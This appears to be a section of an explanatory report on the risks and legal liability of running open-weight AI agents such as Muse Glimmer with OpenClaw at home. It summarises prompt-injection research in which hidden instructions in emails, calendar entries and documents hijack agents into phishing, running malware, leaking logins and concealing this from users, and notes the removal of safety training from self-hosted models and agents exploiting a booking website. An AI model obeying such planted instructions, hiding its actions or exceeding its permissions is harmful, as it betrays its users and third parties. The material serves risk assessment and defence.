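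### A model that fits on a home computer

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters meant for agents. According to Meta's download page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the smaller compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and the larger one needs 32. A high-end gaming PC or a Mac with plenty of memory can meet these requirements. Willison (2026), who tried the model on release day, likes this size because a computer with 32 gigabytes still has room for other programs. On a fast Nvidia card, the model can generate 233 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second.

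In Meta's tests, Muse Glimmer solved 76 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, and completed 66 percent of the tasks in a test of operating a computer through its screen. It scored under 24 percent on a banking test. A household can expect it to manage many errands but to fail at complicated ones often enough that someone needs to watch it. Compressing the model for the smaller card lowers its average score on 15 common benchmarks by 1 percent. The page gives no figure for how compression affects safety.

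The same page has ready-made commands for connecting the model to OpenClaw, and one of them includes an option named "accept-risk". A householder may paste in the command without noticing the option, which a claimant's lawyer could then use against them.

### Privacy, cost and independence

Privacy is the most obvious reason to run a model at home. IMDA warns that OpenClaw may pass a user's files and emails, without the user realising, to the company that hosts the model. With a local model, that text can stay on the user's computer. This also protects other people, such as the clients of a bookkeeper whose agent reads their invoices.

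A local model doesn't guarantee privacy, because the agent can still send files to the wrong person. Meta tested whether models respect the setting in which someone shared personal information. Its Muse Glimmer had a violation score of 26.4, compared with 12.1 for Google's Gemma 4 and 53.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6, two open-weight models of similar size. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a launch post from Hugging Face, which hosts the download, demonstrates how the model can also set up a copy of itself on a rented server. Anyone who does this for speed is again sending their data to an outside company.

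Cost matters most to people whose agents run all day. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* links Meta's return to open models to the rising price of hosted models and to firms' wish for control. Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity to run an open model.

Running a model locally also means that no provider can withdraw it or refuse a legitimate job. Forrester, a research firm, reports that Hugging Face switched to a self-hosted open-weight model, GLM-5.2, when other models' safeguards restricted its defenders during a security investigation. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days and kept stolen credentials inside its own systems. A small firm might have the same need after a security breach.

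### What a provider would otherwise do

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, filter dangerous requests and suspend accounts. It can also correct a fault for every customer at once or withdraw the model. Meta can do none of this for a copy of its model on somebody's own computer. The model's download page recently showed 136,783 downloads in a month.

Early versions of Muse Glimmer's compressed files could give the model conflicting instructions about how much to reason. Meta fixed the files and told people to download them again, but anyone who didn't return to the page still has the old version. That fault was minor, but a fix for a serious one would also depend on users downloading the files again.

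Meta strongly recommends surrounding the model with additional guardrails and suggests human confirmation before irreversible actions. Few households could build a guardrail system, though they can require confirmation. OpenClaw's approval prompts are off by default, so a user who connects the model to OpenClaw and does nothing else follows neither recommendation.

A model's safety training, which makes it refuse some requests and resist some attacks, is also less dependable once the model is on other people's computers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, warned in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people can get round a self-hosted model's safeguards however well it resists trickery. Some people remove the safeguards deliberately and share the altered model. Further training for an innocent purpose can also weaken them by accident. Hugging Face used data-centre chips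 when it experimented with training Muse Glimmer further, so a householder is more likely to download an altered copy than to make one, and may not know what its publisher changed.

The loss of a provider's safeguards is easy to exaggerate, though. The agents in the Melbourne gym case and at PocketOS both ran on a hosted Claude model, and no provider stepped in before the damage. A downloaded model also has one advantage over a hosted one, because it changes only when the user changes it. If it has sorted a user's email well for six months, the user can run the same model tomorrow, so that record still applies.

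### Resistance to prompt injection

CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones in September 2025. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

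CAISI's newest test of this kind, from July 2026, had better results for open-weight models. Testers put GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, in a simulated office and hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of model, harmful task and hiding place, they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then tried the chosen attacks in new scenarios, where none hijacked GLM-5.2.

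In a second test, an automated system kept developing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted ones. This test is a better guide to how a model would fare against a determined attacker, since CAISI had found earlier that a hosted Claude model which resisted known attacks did much worse against attacks tailored to it. But the test covered only one harmful task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. CAISI also left the hosted models' filters on and gave the open-weight models none. This setup is realistic for home use, but the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

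*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and concealed this from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both hosted models. The rate for Kimi K2, an open-weight model, was 4.8 percent.

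The researchers then selected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on every model, though models without image support could not process some of them.

| Model | How people normally use it | Selected attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open-weight | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Hosted | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without extended reasoning | Open-weight | 35% |
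| Kimi K2, with extended reasoning | Open-weight | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hosted | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hosted | 2.5% |

The open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to attack, but some hosted models were just as vulnerable. Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who finds an attack that works on one of the strongest models can therefore expect it to work on many home agents too.

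These rates overstate the everyday danger, because the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. The models are also from 2025, and none of the open-weight ones would fit on an ordinary home computer.

For models of that size, the best figures come from Meta itself. Attacks succeeded 28.4 percent of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6 percent against Gemma 4 and 40.3 percent against Qwen3.6. Meta included no hosted model in this comparison and used different attacks from those in the competition, so the figures don't show how much safer a hosted model would be. They show that a household can reduce its risk considerably by its choice among similar home models.

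The security company F5 also advises against judging a model by whether it is hosted. On its scale of resistance to attack, where higher is better, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93, the open-weight MiniMax-M2 about 80 and various Qwen models between 60 and 80. F5 has a commercial interest in selling protection for both kinds of model, but its results are consistent with those from the competition.

### Unsafe actions

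There is less evidence on how often open-weight agents do harm without an attacker. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved developing ways to exploit software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, didn't stop it from attempting such work either. A model like that may also be more likely to exploit a weakness it finds in a booking website.

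However, Kimi K3 was much worse at this work than the leading American models. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Meta judges Muse Glimmer even weaker than Meta's hosted model. A model that is bad at hacking will break into fewer websites by accident, but the gym's booking system took so little skill to exploit that a weaker model might have managed it too.

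### Licences and volunteer developers

Muse Glimmer is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is" and leaves users responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. The licence excludes liability for damages, including for negligence, unless the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. OpenClaw's licence has a similar disclaimer. Even without a licence, German law makes a donor liable to the recipient only for intent and gross negligence (section 521 of the Civil Code).

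These disclaimers bind only the person who accepts the licence, so a stranger whose files the agent deleted could still sue Meta in negligence, though duty and causation would be hard to prove. The licence would probably prevent a user who had compensated the stranger from recovering that money from Meta.

Suing the other developers would be harder still. A home agent may combine a Meta model that another group has compressed, a free program that runs it, OpenClaw, and skills written by several strangers. It is difficult to prove that any one contributor's conduct caused the harm, which Interface calls the "many hands" problem. Some contributors are volunteers who live abroad, use pseudonyms or have little money. The user is much easier to find, at least if the agent acted through an account in the user's name.

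### The EU Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU will have stronger claims against companies that sell faulty software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product, and it is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

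The directive applies to products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, so the directive almost certainly won't cover copies people already have. A court might have to decide whether a later version counts as a new product.

Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, the final text before signature) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, putting software in an open repository does not normally count as marketing it, and supply by a non-profit organisation is usually outside the rules. This should protect most volunteers, and probably OpenClaw's foundation.

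It is less clear whether the exclusion would protect Meta. Under the directive, even a free product can be part of a commercial activity, and a company may give away one model to attract customers to another. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, and it is debatable whether a model's parameters are source code. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the European Commission has published guidance on what makes open-source software commercial under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, and that selling enterprise editions is one sign. A judge might find that guidance useful, though it doesn't settle the meaning of this directive.

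A firm that builds free software into a product it sells, such as a small home computer with OpenClaw and an open-weight model already installed, is liable for defects in the free parts as well as its own. The volunteers who wrote the free parts are not liable. The firm cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it owes a stranger the full amount even if the user's carelessness contributed to the damage. If it can still update the software, it is also liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Someone harmed by a defect in such a device can therefore sue the firm as well as the household, an option they may not have if the household downloaded the same parts separately.

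The new rules would still not cover most of the harm that agents are known to have done. They cover injury, damage to property unless it is used only professionally, and loss of data that is not used professionally. If an agent deleted a neighbour's family photographs, the neighbour could claim the cost of recovering them. The rules would not cover a lost place in a gym class or a rental company's missing bookings.

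Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it, or puts it into service as part of a business, takes on a manufacturer's liability. A two-person firm that retrains a model and offers it to customers could therefore be strictly liable for its defects, while a hobbyist who retrains one for private use is outside this rule.

### Can the choice of model be careless?

A claimant could argue that the user knowingly chose a weaker model that nobody was monitoring. Meta's own figures show that attacks on Muse Glimmer succeed more than a quarter of the time, and safer models were available for a monthly fee. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to help users learn the risks of models they might adopt. Someone who lets such a model read strangers' emails while it holds a client's bank login has disregarded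 a risk that anyone could look up.

The user could reply that many people run hosted models that did no better in the competition, and nobody calls them careless for that alone. Keeping clients' files away from an outside company is also a precaution. A therapist who sent patients' notes to a provider without permission might face a stronger complaint than one who used a slightly less resistant model at home. A rule against open-weight models would also make everyone depend on a handful of companies, and that dependence would be part of the burden under Hand's formula.

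An example with invented losses shows how much the choice might matter. Suppose that a bookkeeper's agent meets one skilled attack a year, that a successful one would cost clients 5,000 dollars, and that the success rates are those of Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition. Switching to the hosted model would save the clients

(0.048 − 0.005) × 5,000 = 215 dollars

a year, slightly less than a subscription at 20 dollars a month. Now suppose that the bookkeeper instead stops the agent from sending anything without approval, and that this prevents nine tenths of the harm. That saves 216 dollars and costs perhaps half an hour of setting up, plus a few seconds for each message. Once it is in place, switching models would save only about 21 dollars more. If a leak would cost the clients 200,000 dollars, though, switching would still be worth about 860 dollars a year, and a court could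 fairly ask why the bookkeeper had not done it.

Choosing an open-weight model is seldom careless in itself. It becomes careless when the user gives the model work that its known weaknesses make dangerous and does nothing to compensate. Using a copy whose publisher has deliberately removed its safety training is much harder to defend when the agent has access to other people's accounts. A researcher who studies the same copy in a sandbox with no credentials puts hardly anyone at risk.

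If a malicious email hijacked the agent, an expert could test whether the choice of model mattered by trying the same email on the hosted models the user might have chosen. Courts may find this evidence unusually good because the user's copy of the model can be tested again years later, while a provider may have retired a hosted model.

The lack of another defendant should not affect whether the user was careless. Carelessness depends on the risk to other people, and a developer's lack of money does not make its model more dangerous. Users still have a practical reason for caution when there is no other defendant, since they may have to pay for the whole loss.

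### Taking over the provider's work

A user who runs a model without a provider should take on the provider's jobs that an ordinary person can do. The first is to download the model from its original developer and record its version. Checking the download page once a month takes ten minutes and would have been enough to find Meta's correction. The program that runs the model also needs updates.

Users should also compare published attack results before choosing a model. The results for Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 differ by almost 15 percentage points, and comparing them takes a minute.

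The most valuable extra precaution is to keep text from strangers away from powerful tools. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and stop untrusted text from controlling it. A household can do this simply by letting one agent read and summarise incoming email without being able to send messages, make payments or delete files, and keeping those powers for tasks that involve no outside text. This matters with any model, but more with one that attackers can hijack a quarter of the time.

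Finally, the user has to be able to stop the agent and explain afterwards what it did, because no provider will notice odd behaviour or keep a second copy of the conversation. A householder who cannot check on a local agent while away should shut it down before leaving. A firm that uses one for clients should assign someone to read its logs.
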